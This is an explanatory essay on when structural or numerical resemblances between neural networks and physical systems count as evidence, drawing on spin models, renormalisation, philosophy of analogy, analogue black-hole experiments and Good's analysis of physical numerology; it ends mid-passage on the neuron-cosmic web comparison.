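# Analogies between neural networks and physical systems: when structural resemblance is evidence and when it is not

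## What is being compared when a neural network is likened to a physical system?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units, and what it computes depends on the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts those strengths until the program performs well on a set of examples. Physicists had long studied materials that also consist of many simple interacting parts, such as the atoms of a magnet, and in the 1970s and 1980s some of them began to apply that field's concepts and mathematics to neural networks. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work of this kind. *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) likens the description of Hopfield's network, which stores and restores images, to the energy of a system of atomic magnets.

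Researchers now compare neural networks with glasses, substances that change phase, brains and evolving populations, and draw conclusions about learning from the similarities. Judging those conclusions requires some knowledge of both sides of the comparison and of the terms philosophers use to analyze analogies.

### The physics: spins, energy and temperature

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a tiny magnet, and the whole piece is magnetic when enough of them line up. The Ising model, which Ernst Ising studied with his adviser Wilhelm Lenz and published in 1925, keeps little more than that. It puts a variable called a spin on each site of a regular grid, and each spin sᵢ is either +1 or −1. Every arrangement of the spins has an energy

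E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the coupling Jᵢⱼ sets how strongly spins i and j interact, and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. In Ising's version J has the same positive value for all neighbouring pairs and is zero for the rest. A neighbouring pair then contributes −J if its spins agree and +J if they differ, so the energy is lowest when all the spins point the same way. The formula is an example of an energy function: it assigns a number to each state of a system, and the system's dynamics tend to lower that number.

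Raising the temperature makes neighbouring spins less likely to align. A system in equilibrium at temperature T (measured in units of energy) is in a state of energy E with probability P ∝ exp(−E/T), the Boltzmann distribution. Temperature in this formula measures the strength of random fluctuation. For two neighbouring spins on their own, with J = 1, the state with both up is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the state with the first up and the second down at T = 1, but only about 1.2 times as probable at T = 10.

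The magnetisation is the average of all the spins. At high temperature it is near zero, because ups and downs cancel. Below a critical temperature, in a large grid of two or more dimensions, most spins share a direction and the magnetisation is clearly non-zero. A measurable quantity that is near zero in one phase and non-zero in the other is called an order parameter. Calculating the magnetisation exactly means summing over every arrangement of the spins, and a hundred spins have about 10³⁰ arrangements. Much of the mathematics later applied to neural networks was first developed to avoid computing this sum.

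"Phase transition" has a stricter meaning in physics than in ordinary speech, and Kadanoff (2010) explains why in *Theories of Matter*. The model's equilibrium properties all follow from the logarithm of the sum of exp(−E/T) over all states. With finitely many spins, this sum has finitely many terms, all smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth and none of these properties can jump or become infinite. A singularity can appear only in the limit of infinitely many spins. A real magnet has so many atoms that the smoothing is too slight to see. In simulations of small systems, the magnetisation's response to a weak external field has a visibly smooth peak near the critical temperature, and the peak grows taller as the number of spins increases.

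The order parameter jumps at a first-order transition, as density does when water boils, but grows from zero without a jump at a continuous transition. A continuous transition occurs at a critical point, where fluctuations become correlated over all length scales.

Some changes look like phase transitions but are not. Thomas Andrews found in 1869 that below about 31 °C, the density of carbon dioxide jumps as the pressure falls and the liquid turns to vapour. Above that temperature, the density changes continuously. Slightly above it, the change can still be steep, but it is called a crossover because the curve would stay smooth in a container of any size. A single steep curve from a system of one size is therefore not enough to tell a phase transition from a crossover.

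If the couplings vary randomly from pair to pair, some positive and some negative, the model describes a disordered magnet called a spin glass. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) describes the two standard versions. In the Edwards–Anderson model only neighbouring spins interact, while in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model every spin interacts with every other. Random signs produce conflicts. For example, no arrangement of three spins joined by two positive couplings and one negative satisfies all three pairs. Many such conflicts give the energy function many separate valleys, and a cooling spin glass settles into one of them, with its spins frozen in directions that look random. Physicists understand the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model well, but they do not yet know whether the Edwards–Anderson model, which is closer to real materials, has the same properties.

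The renormalisation group (RG) is a method for systems in which fluctuations of every size matter at once. Kenneth Wilson put the theory together in 1971, as *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) recounts. In a simple version, one step groups the spins into small blocks, replaces each block with a single new spin, and calculates which couplings between the new spins would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones. The step turns one energy function H into another, H′ = R(H). Lesne's *Regularization, renormalization, and renormalization groups* describes the repeated step as a flow in a space of models. One looks in that flow for fixed points, the energy functions that the step leaves unchanged, H* = R(H*). Because averaging discards detail, the step has no inverse, so the renormalisation group is not, strictly speaking, a group.

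Fixed points account for universality, in which systems that differ in detail behave identically at large scale. Near the critical point of a fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to a power of the distance from the critical temperature. Andrews's data put the power close to one third, whereas the early theory of Johannes van der Waals predicts one half. The magnetisation of a three-dimensional Ising magnet shrinks with the same power as the fluid, although its spins have little in common with carbon dioxide molecules. Fraser (2018), in *The development of renormalization group methods for particle physics*, attributes such agreement to the fixed point, which determines the qualitative behaviour, rather than to the energy function from which the flow started. Repeated averaging removes the differences between fluid and magnet.

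### The network: weights, loss and training

A unit in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units form layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The whole network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the set of all the weights. A network with more weights than are needed to fit its training data is overparameterised.

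Training needs a measure of error. For n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output yᵢ, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where ℓ penalises the gap between actual and desired output. The loss landscape is this quantity viewed as a function of all the weights. Gradient descent repeatedly replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ): the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far each step goes the other way. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is cheaper and makes the path through the landscape noisy. What they care about in the end is generalisation, the network's performance on examples outside the training set.

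Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that nothing in this procedure is hidden. An experimenter can record every weight, gradient and unit output. With magnets, experiments show the overall transition, but the interactions of single atoms have to come from a model. Researchers can therefore often directly check a conclusion about a network that is drawn from physics.

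Language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text, have another temperature. Such a network assigns a score z to each candidate for the next piece, and the software around it picks one at random with probability P ∝ exp(z/T). This is the Boltzmann distribution with minus the score in place of the energy. Two candidates whose scores differ by 2 have odds of 7.4 to 1 at T = 1, the same as for the pair of spins. The odds are about 55 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 2.7 to 1 at T = 2. This sampling temperature is unrelated to the noise in training. Users set it after training, and changing it does not change the weights.

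### Two mappings under one name

People who liken a network to a magnet may have either of two quite different correspondences in mind.

| In the magnet | Units as spins | Weights as spins |
|---|---|---|
| The spins, which change | States of the units (active or inactive) | The weights |
| The couplings, which stay fixed | The weights | Set by the training data |
| The energy | A function of the units' states | The loss |
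| The temperature | Randomness in how units switch | Noise from random batches |
| The process described | A trained network at work | Training |

Hopfield's model of memory belongs in the middle column, and most recent theory of training belongs in the right-hand one. The two are easy to confuse. Pei's dictionary of corresponding terms pairs spins with artificial neurons and couplings with weights, but it also pairs the energy of a spin glass with the loss. The loss varies with the weights, which should be fixed if they correspond to couplings. A writer could then apply a result about the valleys of a spin glass to memories in one paragraph and to training in the next, without an argument connecting the two.

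Even in a consistent mapping, some correspondences are weaker than others. Huang and Deng (2026) use the right-hand mapping in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, but caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, since it depends on the data and usually shifts when the training protocol changes. They list batch noise as an "effective temperature", but note that this noise is stronger in some directions than in others and varies with the weights themselves. Training under such noise need not settle into a Boltzmann distribution, so the formula that gives "temperature" its meaning in physics may not apply.

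### A vocabulary for analogies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the common form of an argument from analogy. A well-understood system, the source, resembles another system, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target probably or plausibly has it too. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the source's features that the target is not yet known to have or lack.

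The philosopher Mary Hesse added a distinction in 1966 between formal and material analogy. Two systems are formally analogous if equations of the same form describe them. They are materially analogous if they share properties that are known independently of a common equation. Hesse used the second term more narrowly, for similarities that people can observe before they have a theory, such as the similarity between an echo and a reflection. Water in a pipe and current in a wire illustrate all of these terms. Poiseuille's law describes steady, non-turbulent flow in the pipe, and Ohm's law describes the current in the wire.

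| | Pipe (source) | Wire (target) | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the flow | Pressure difference Δp | Voltage difference Δv | Positive |
| What flows | Volume per second, Q | Charge per second, i | Positive |
| Law | Δp = kQ | Δv = Ri | Positive, formal |
| Is the flowing quantity conserved? | Yes | Yes | Positive, material |
| Effect of doubling the radius | k falls to 1/16 | R falls to 1/4 | Negative |
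| Does the law fail for strong flows? | Yes, turbulence sets in | Not yet tested | Neutral |

The last row describes an imagined early experimenter who knows about turbulence but has never sent a strong current through a wire. An experiment would move that row into one of the other classes. The difference in the row on radius can't be seen in the shared equation. Fluid drags against the wall of the pipe and moves fastest in the middle, while the current in a uniform wire spreads evenly across it. Someone who reasoned from pipes to wires knowing only the common form of the two laws would correctly predict that doubling the driving difference doubles the flow, but would be wrong by a factor of four about the effect of doubling the wire's radius.

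### Four uses of an analogy

An analogy can suggest a hypothesis. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, noted that pointed metal attracts electricity, and asked for an experiment to find out whether it also attracts lightning. The list gave a reason to run the experiment, which settled the question. An analogy can also mislead. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks and searched the spectra of light for musical harmonies, but quantum theory later explained spectra in a different way.

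An analogy can also provide a method of calculation. Fraser shows that Wilson and his collaborators brought RG methods into particle physics by matching quantities that play the same role in the equations but have very different physical meanings. The calculations worked even though the mapping did not preserve causal relations. Knuuttila and Loettgers, in *Magnetized Memories*, trace the mathematics of the Ising model through spin glasses to Hopfield's network. The philosopher Paul Humphreys holds that such transfers often don't need an analogy, because a scientist can check directly whether the assumptions behind the mathematics are true of the new system. Knuuttila and Loettgers reply that it is hard to see how anyone could have done this in Hopfield's case, and that a shared idea, collective behaviour arising from many interactions, guided the choice of mathematics. On either view, a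 borrowed calculation needs its own justification for the new system.

Analogies can also be used to support a conclusion or explain a phenomenon, and it is for these uses that we need to ask whether structural resemblance is evidence. In an example of support from pharmacology, a researcher named Schaumann noticed in 1934 that meperidine, a compound chemically similar to morphine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann inferred that meperidine might also kill pain, and later trials showed that it does. The resemblance made the claim more credible before anyone had tested it. Deep learning theorists have similarly argued from spin glasses that large networks have few poor local minima where training could get stuck, though Huang and Deng note that the assumptions behind the comparison remain unverified for practical networks. The strength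 of any such argument depends on how the shared properties are connected to the inferred one.

An explanation must do more than make a claim credible. It must give a reason why the phenomenon occurs. Near their critical points, a fluid and a magnet follow power laws with the same exponent, but this striking resemblance explains nothing by itself. The renormalization group (RG) calculation explains it by identifying which details of the two systems make no difference. Rodriguez (2021) attributes what is distinctive about this explanation to a particular combination of physical and formal analogies, so the resemblance contributes to the explanation alongside a derivation. Without a derivation or a new prediction, physical language applied to a network only redescribes known facts in another field's vocabulary. For example, a report that a network "froze into a valley" during training may mean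 only that its loss stopped falling.

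## When does a shared equation support an inference from one system to another?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example published by Peter Achinstein in 1964 against the idea that every similarity between two systems lends some support to a further one. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan has the same colour as a second, the second has the same colour as the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Congruence between line segments, which means having the same length, obeys the same three rules. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would take this as a reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

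An equation has more structure than these three rules, and two systems that obey the same equation share everything that follows from it. Inferring one of these consequences is a deduction, only as risky as the claim that both systems obey the equation. But people who liken a network to a magnet usually want more than this. They may want to transfer a feature that the equation doesn't determine, such as the effect of radius, which the law shared by pipes and wires leaves open. Or they may not know whether the target obeys the equation under the conditions that interest them. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true to support an inference in these cases.

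### Counting similarities and matching structures

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, any other property of the first belongs to the second with probability 0.9. But a thing has no definite number of properties, and whoever makes the argument chooses which ones to list. A physicist could make a network and a spin glass agree in nine respects out of ten, or in only two, by changing the list.

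The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a better measure in 1983, called structure mapping. It gives little weight to isolated features, more to relations, and most to systems of relations connected by something like causation or mathematical implication. Gentner called this connectedness systematicity. A shared equation is highly systematic, which may be part of why analogies from physics are so attractive.

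But a more systematic match can favour a less plausible inference. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 C. P. McKay suggested by analogy that simple organisms might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, and probably more hospitable. Yet Antarctica matches present-day Mars more systematically, because both are freezing. Judging the analogy by how systematic it is would therefore favour life on Mars today over life on Mars then, although cold makes life less likely. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes systematicity as a preference that people show when they match two systems, and calls the resulting inferences candidates. Someone still has to check that they fit the mapping and contradict nothing already known about the target. Structure mapping is therefore a good account of where inferences come from, but most of the work of judging them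 remains.

### What connects the shared features to the inferred one

Hesse's account, from 1966, has three conditions for a good argument from analogy:

- **Material analogy.** The systems share observable properties as well as an equation.
- **Causal relations.** In the source, the shared properties have a causal connection with the property that the argument transfers.
- **No essential difference.** Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

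The material condition is meant to exclude cases like Mathieu's equation, which describes both the vibration of an elliptical membrane and the balance of an acrobat. None of the acrobat's properties resemble the corresponding properties of the membrane, so Hesse concluded that the analogy was useless for prediction.

The condition also excludes arguments that worked. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), gives the example of gravity and static electricity, which obey the same field law apart from a sign. In 1769 Joseph Priestley compared a hollow charged sphere, which has no electrical influence on anything inside it, with a hollow massive shell, which exerts no gravitational pull inside. He correctly suggested that electric force, like gravity, weakens with the square of the distance. Mathematicians also regularly argue from analogy, although they have no observable properties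 to compare. Fraser traced particle physicists' borrowing of renormalisation methods to purely formal analogies, which is another problem for Hesse.

The causal condition is more promising, since it rules out the swans and explains why the cold matters on Mars, but it is still too strict. Franklin knew of a strong correlation, but no causal connection, between the twelve shared properties and the attraction to metal points, and that was enough to justify an experiment. The condition also can't account for analogies in mathematics, which contains no causes.

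Paul Bartha's 2010 account also requires a connection but allows it to take other forms, such as a correlation or a proof. Bartha requires a "prior association", a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be transferred. He also requires "potential for generalisation", meaning there is some reason to think the same kind of connection could exist in the target and no known difference that would break it.

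In one of Bartha's examples, the known fact is that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, and the question is whether the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways that look essential, so it is unclear whether the analogy meets Hesse's last condition. Bartha would look at the proof. For a rectangle with sides a and b, the average (a + b)/2 is never smaller than √(ab), and the two are equal only if a = b. The perimeter fixes the average, so the area ab is largest when the sides are equal. The proof relies on an inequality between averages and products, which also holds for three numbers. For a box with sides a, b and c, the areas ab, bc and ca add up to half the surface area and multiply to the square of the volume, so applying the inequality to them proves that the cube has the largest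 volume.

Bartha's conditions also rule out the mistaken inference from the radius of a pipe to the radius of a wire, because the wire has no counterpart to the drag that connects radius with resistance in the pipe. Meeting the conditions shows only that an argument's conclusion is worth investigating, and Bartha does not offer a way to turn this into a probability.

### When facts about the target do the work

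Norton doubts that any list of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. In Norton's view, a particular fact about the systems justifies each inference, and similarity is mostly a convenient way of stating that fact. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then merged with the bright part, as sunlit peaks do on Earth at dawn. Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains, and calculated that the highest rise about four miles. The inference depends on sunlight travelling in straight lines and casting shadows on the Moon. Norton points out that instead of comparing the Moon with the Earth, Galileo could have compared it with a face turning towards a lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first.

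Engineers treat analogies in the same way. In a pipe carrying hot gas, turbulent eddies carry both momentum and heat to the wall. If the same process carries both, a dimensionless measure of friction, f, and a dimensionless measure of heat transfer, the Stanton number St, should satisfy f/8 = St. This equation, the modern form of the Reynolds analogy, is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers tested it by measuring both quantities, and found that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

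An analogy can also be good for one inference and bad for another. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. In the model, a surface energy similar to a drop's surface tension holds the nucleus together against the electrical repulsion of its protons. For a nucleus with Z protons and A particles in total, the model implies that the slightest disturbance will split it once Z²/A reaches about 42. Uranium-238 has a value of about 36, so the model correctly suggests that it should be prone to fission. But the model puts the energy levels of excited nuclei too far apart.

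The encyclopedia objects that Norton gives us no guidance when we are trying to establish the common fact itself. Nineteenth-century physicists who likened atoms to tuning forks did not know whether the two shared the relevant fact, and Norton's only advice to them is to find out. That seems to me the right advice when it is possible to follow.

Humphreys's view, that borrowed mathematics needs no analogy if a scientist can check its assumptions, is a close relative of Norton's. Humphreys calls an equation together with those assumptions a template. The diffusion equation is a good illustration:

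∂u/∂t = D ∇²u

Here u is the concentration of a substance, and D sets how fast it spreads. The equation follows if the total amount of the substance stays the same and the substance flows from high concentration to low at a rate proportional to the gradient. Ink in still water meets both conditions, and so does heat in an iron bar that does no work, with temperature in place of concentration. An experimenter can confirm this for heat with thermometers, without relying on any evidence about ink.

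This explains an episode that is awkward for other accounts. Scientists once inferred from the flow of fluids that heat is a conserved substance. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so it is not conserved in general. Hesse held that the analogy then became unacceptable. Scientists did have to abandon the conclusion that heat is a substance, but the equation for heat flow survived because it requires heat to be conserved only within the bar.

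Discussing Hopfield's network, Knuuttila and Loettgers object that we cannot always check assumptions. The hardest cases are targets that nobody can examine at all.

### Can a fluid be evidence about a black hole?

In 1975 Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit faint thermal radiation. The radiation from black holes of the sizes astronomers detect would be far too weak to pick out against the background radiation that fills the universe. A known weakness of the calculation is that it traces the radiation back to waves near the horizon that are so short that the underlying theory should no longer apply to them.

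In 1981 William Unruh proposed using a moving fluid as a substitute for a black hole. If a fluid flows faster than sound, sound waves cannot travel upstream, so the place where the flow reaches the speed of sound acts as a horizon. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole. Sound near its horizon obeys equations of the same form as those in Hawking's calculation, and the same steps predict a thermal emission of sound. As in Hawking's calculation, these steps involve waves so short that the equations may not apply to them, in this case waves shorter than the distance between the fluid's molecules. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported detecting this emission in a cloud of ultracold atoms.

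Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, argue that such a result can be evidence about black holes, but not because the equations match. The match alone gives no reason to connect the assumptions behind the fluid model with those behind the black hole model. A common assumption could connect them, namely that physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation. Calculations by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold in 2005 suggest that this is true under certain conditions, whatever the system consists of. An experiment on a fluid can then make the common assumption more credible, which in turn makes radiation from black holes more credible.

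A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that X has probability 0.5. The source result, here sonic radiation, has probability 0.9 if X is true and 0.3 if it is false. For the target result, radiation from black holes, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that the source and target results are connected only through X. Before the experiment, the target result has probability

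0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If the experiment succeeds, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of X:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The target result then has probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. A failed experiment would have lowered the probability of X to 0.125 and that of the target result to 0.275.

The target's probability rises by 0.15, which is the rise in the probability of X (0.25) multiplied by the difference X makes to the target's probability (0.6). If the target does not depend on X, that difference is zero and the target's probability stays the same, however closely the equations match. It also stays the same if the source result was equally likely with or without X. The shared equation does not appear in the calculation. Dardashti and colleagues give it the more modest role of helping people find an assumption like X.

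More experiments help less and less. If each new kind of fluid is independent evidence of the same strength, the probabilities change as follows:

| Successful kinds of source | Probability of X | Probability of the target result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.80 |

The target's probability can never exceed 0.8, because that is its value when X is certain. No experiment on a fluid can rule out anything else that might prevent black holes from radiating.

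### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, think that the argument begs the question because it relies on a theoretical framework, quantum fields on a curved spacetime, that nobody has confirmed for black holes. Detecting Hawking's radiation was supposed to test that framework. Experiments on fluids can show that anything the framework accurately describes will radiate, but they do not show that it accurately describes real black holes. Restating the argument in terms of probabilities does not help, in their view, because the restated argument already assumes that black holes depend on X.

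The charge of circularity looks too strong, because assuming a dependence is not the same as assuming radiation. In the example above, the target depends on X from the start, and its probability is still only 0.5. But Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiments cannot test the dependence, and this greatly affects the result. Someone might give the dependence a one in ten chance of being real, and otherwise leave the target at 0.5 whatever happens to X. For this person, a successful experiment raises the target's probability from 0.5 to 0.515, and no number of further experiments can raise it above 0.53. Most of the disagreement is about how likely the dependence is to be real.

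Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, try to give reasons for the dependence. They object that the charge of circularity would also rule out Galileo's argument for lunar mountains, which was good even though nobody in 1610 had confirmed that light travels in straight lines on the Moon. They use Hesse's idea of material analogy but read it more liberally than most, counting a similarity as material if experts can recognise it before making the inference. Black holes and dumb holes both have a stable horizon and an upper limit on wave speed, and in both, unknown or different physics at very small scales might interfere. Physicists can accept these similarities without accepting Hawking's calculation. Nappo and Cangiotti conclude that the experiments give limited support, which further findings could overturn.

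Their case is weakest on the requirement that there be no critical difference. They cite Unruh's remark that it is hard to imagine what could make black holes behave differently from the fluids. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has an established theory of gravity at these scales, and we may be unaware of critical differences because we know little about black holes. So the dependence probably deserves more than a negligible probability, though it's hard to say how much more.

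The two accounts also give experimenters different advice. Dardashti and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, a result teaches more about the target when the source is less well understood, because a result everyone expected can't change their confidence much. Nappo and Cangiotti prefer familiar materials, since a meaningful test requires knowing how the material behaves. For example, if poor understanding of a fluid raises the chance of an apparent success without X from 0.3 to 0.6, then a success raises the probability of the claim about the target only to 0.56.

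### Why networks are an easier case

A trained network is much more like a pendulum than a black hole, because researchers can look inside it. Crowther and colleagues note that physicists can study resonance in an electrical circuit and apply the results to a pendulum because they can also examine the pendulum and confirm that it is the same kind of oscillator. Similarly, researchers can often test the shared assumption in the network, or test the conclusion directly.

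Testing the conclusion directly also gives stronger evidence. Suppose a direct test is as reliable as the fluid experiment, coming out positive with probability 0.9 if the target result is real and 0.3 if it is not. One success raises the probability of the target result from 0.5 to 0.75, compared with 0.65 by the indirect route, and repeated independent successes can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. When a paper supports a claim about networks mainly by comparison with a magnet, it is worth asking why no direct test was run. There may be a good reason, such as cost.

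Many arguments from physics to networks also lack a new observation like the one that gives a dumb-hole experiment its evidential force. For example, physicists worked out much of spin-glass theory before anyone applied it to deep learning. Bartha argues that an analogy built from known facts cannot confirm a hypothesis in the Bayesian sense, because those facts already shaped the prior probabilities. Such an analogy can still be a reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

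Checking whether a shared equation applies to a network can take work even when researchers have access to the network. For example, a researcher who treats batch noise as a temperature may still have to show that training settles into something close to a Boltzmann distribution. Similarly, a researcher who has recorded a billion weights still has to work out which combination of them corresponds to a magnetisation.

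Researchers also cannot examine some networks, such as a model ten times larger than any yet trained. An inference about such a model from smaller ones assumes that the same behaviour continues at the larger size. But researchers can test this kind of assumption in a way that those who study black holes cannot. They can use small networks to predict the behaviour of medium-sized ones, train the medium-sized ones, and see how often the predictions fail.

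## How can a numerical match be told from numerology?

A comparison can also rest on numbers alone, as when a simple formula reproduces a measured constant, or two unrelated systems give the same value for some statistic, and no shared equation explains the agreement. Some of these matches have led to major theories and others to nothing, and it is often hard to tell at the time which will happen.

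In *A Quantal Hypothesis for Hadrons and the Judging of Physical Numerology*, the statistician I. J. Good uses "numerology" without its old occult meaning. He calls a formula numerological for anyone who thinks that nobody has explained it. For example, exp(π√67/3) equals 5,280, the number of feet in a mile, to one part in 300 million. Number theory explains why the expression is so close to a whole number, but the match with the number of feet in a mile is a coincidence. Good calls a formula correct if a good theory, perhaps not yet discovered, would explain it, and partly correct if a theory would explain why it is a good approximation.

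### Weighing a formula

Good asks how many digits the formula gets right, whether it agrees with measurements within their error, and whether the agreement has improved or worsened since publication. He also asks how simple the formula is, how probable it was before anyone compared it with data, whether it is likely to survive future measurements, and whether it belongs to a family of similar formulas that also fit.

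Counting digits can overstate the accuracy of a numerical match. Good had a formula for the ratio of the neutron's mass to the proton's, which is about 1.001378. For the part that the formula was meant to explain, 0.001378, it was accurate to about one part in 160,000. It seemed accurate to one part in 100 million when measured against the whole ratio, but most of that accuracy came from the 1 in front.

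For the evidence in favour of a formula being exact, Good gives a rule of thumb:

weight = n − 0.217(s² − 1)

Here n is the number of correct digits, and s is the discrepancy between formula and measurement in standard errors. The number of digits need not be whole. Accuracy to one part in 50,000, for example, gives n = log₁₀ 50,000 ≈ 4.7. The weight is an exponent of ten, so a weight of 2 multiplies the odds on the formula by 100. The first term raises the weight for a close match, because a wrong formula would rarely land so near the measured value. The second lowers it when the formula misses by more than the measurement error allows. For a formula with n = 4.7, the weight falls to zero when s reaches about 4.8, and beyond that the evidence counts against the formula.

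### The proton, the electron and 6π⁵

In *The Ratio of Proton and Electron Masses*, Lenz (1951) pointed out that the ratio matched 6π⁵, or about 1836.118, in every digit then known. Taken alone, the match favours the formula by something like 50,000 to 1. But one could write down many formulas, and some are bound to come close.

To allow for this, Good ranked numbers and operations by how readily they turn up in physics, using his own judgement and counts from two articles. An ingredient of rank r has probability 2/((r + 1)(r + 2)). In Lenz's formula, 6 has rank 6, raising to a power has rank 7, π has rank 9 and 5 has rank 13. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 6 million. Corrections, mainly because physicists already knew the rough size of the ratio, raise this to 1 in 6,300, or 10⁻³·⁸. Subtracting 3.8 from 4.7 leaves a score of 0.9, which suggests odds of about 8 to 1 in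 favour of the formula when Lenz proposed it. Good scored seven formulas for the ratio, and only this one came out above zero. A formula by A. F. Parker-Rhodes was accurate to 6.2 digits but scored −4.8 because it is so complicated.

The score seems too favorable to Lenz because it measures how likely one is to come across 6π⁵ among formulas of its type, but leaves out the chance that the mass ratio has any such formula. A physicist who puts that chance at one in a hundred should subtract another 2, which makes the score −1.1.

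Better measurements have since shown that the formula is not exact. The Particle Data Group (2026) gives the ratio as 1836.152673426, with a standard error of 0.000000032. The formula is still accurate to about one part in 50,000, but its error of 0.035 is about a million standard errors. Good's rule gives a weight of around minus 250 billion. A letter to Physics Today marking the 66th anniversary of Lenz's note said that the match still holds "to good approximation". That is true, but the match has not become any closer as measurements have become far more precise since 1951. The formula could still be partly correct, and Good would not have been surprised if it were, but no accepted theory leads to it.

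Good's own formula is an even better test of the method. It sets the neutron's excess mass over the proton, as a fraction of the proton's mass, equal to 136/720 times a slightly adjusted version of the fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. In 1989 the formula fitted to within half a standard error. Good calculated that the data favoured it by 83,000 to 1, gave it a prior probability between 1 in 36,000 and 1 in 1,800, and got odds between 2 to 1 and 46 to 1 in its favour. With the Particle Data Group's current masses, the formula misses by about 15 standard errors, and the weight is below −45.

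The width of Good's range was a warning. Linnemann and Wüthrich (2026) found in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that physicists who study gravitational waves treat a conclusion that depends heavily on the choice of prior as a reason to collect more data rather than as confirmation, and more data did settle the question of Good's formula.

### Two matches that led somewhere

In 1815 William Prout suggested that all atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. This is false as an exact law, but in a table of 49 atomic weights as chemists knew them around 1960, Good counted 27 within 0.1 of a whole number. If the weights were scattered at random, each would have a one in five chance of falling that close, so the average count would be 9.8. If they were also independent, the probability of 27 or more would be about 1 in 16 million.

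Nuclear physics explains both the pattern and the exceptions. A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which have nearly the same mass, so the mass of a single nucleus is close to a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The match is inexact because the two masses differ slightly and because some mass is lost as energy when the particles bind together. Many elements are also mixtures of nuclei with different numbers of neutrons, so their average weight can fall anywhere between two whole numbers. Good uses the case to argue against discarding a hypothesis merely because a statistical test rejects its exact form. Rejecting Prout's hypothesis on those grounds would have meant discarding a clue to the structure of the atom.

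Johann Balmer's formula of 1885 gives the wavelengths λ of the visible light that hydrogen emits. In its modern form it is

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5, 6

A single constant, R, fits four lines. Larger values of n give further lines in the ultraviolet, and replacing the 2 with 1 or 3 gives new series with the same R, so the formula does very well on Good's last question, about families. Niels Bohr did not know the formula when he began to work on the atom. After Hans Marius Hansen showed it to him, Bohr explained it by postulating that electrons can occupy only certain orbits. His theory also gave the value of R from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant, so R no longer had to be fitted.

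Lenz's formula fits one number and predicts no others. Good tried to extend his own formula to a family of numbers. He compared eight pairs of particles, expecting the relative mass difference in each pair to be a whole-number multiple of the one for the neutron and proton. Together, the data for seven pairs favoured this by 17.5 million to 1. The eighth pair gave a multiple of 0.26 ± 0.15. The nearest whole number is zero, which would require the two particles to have the same mass. Good then restricted the hypothesis to particles without the heavy bottom quark. This was physically reasonable, but he did it after seeing the result, and the 17.5 million figure doesn't account for that.

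### Brain tissue and the cosmic web

Choices made after looking at the data matter even more when someone compares images of two complicated systems. On the largest scales, galaxies, gas and dark matter form a network of filaments around nearly empty regions, called the cosmic web. Pictures of it look a lot like pictures of nerve cells. Vazza and Feletti (2020), in *The Quantitative Comparison Between the Neuronal Network and the Cosmic Web*, set out to measure the likeness. Franco Vazza is an astrophysicist and Alberto Feletti a neurosurgeon. They took slices of human cerebral cortex and cerebellum 4 micrometres thick, stained to show the filaments inside neurons, and 12 slices of a simulated cube of the universe 100 megaparsecs across. (A megaparsec, Mpc, is about 3.3 million light-years.)

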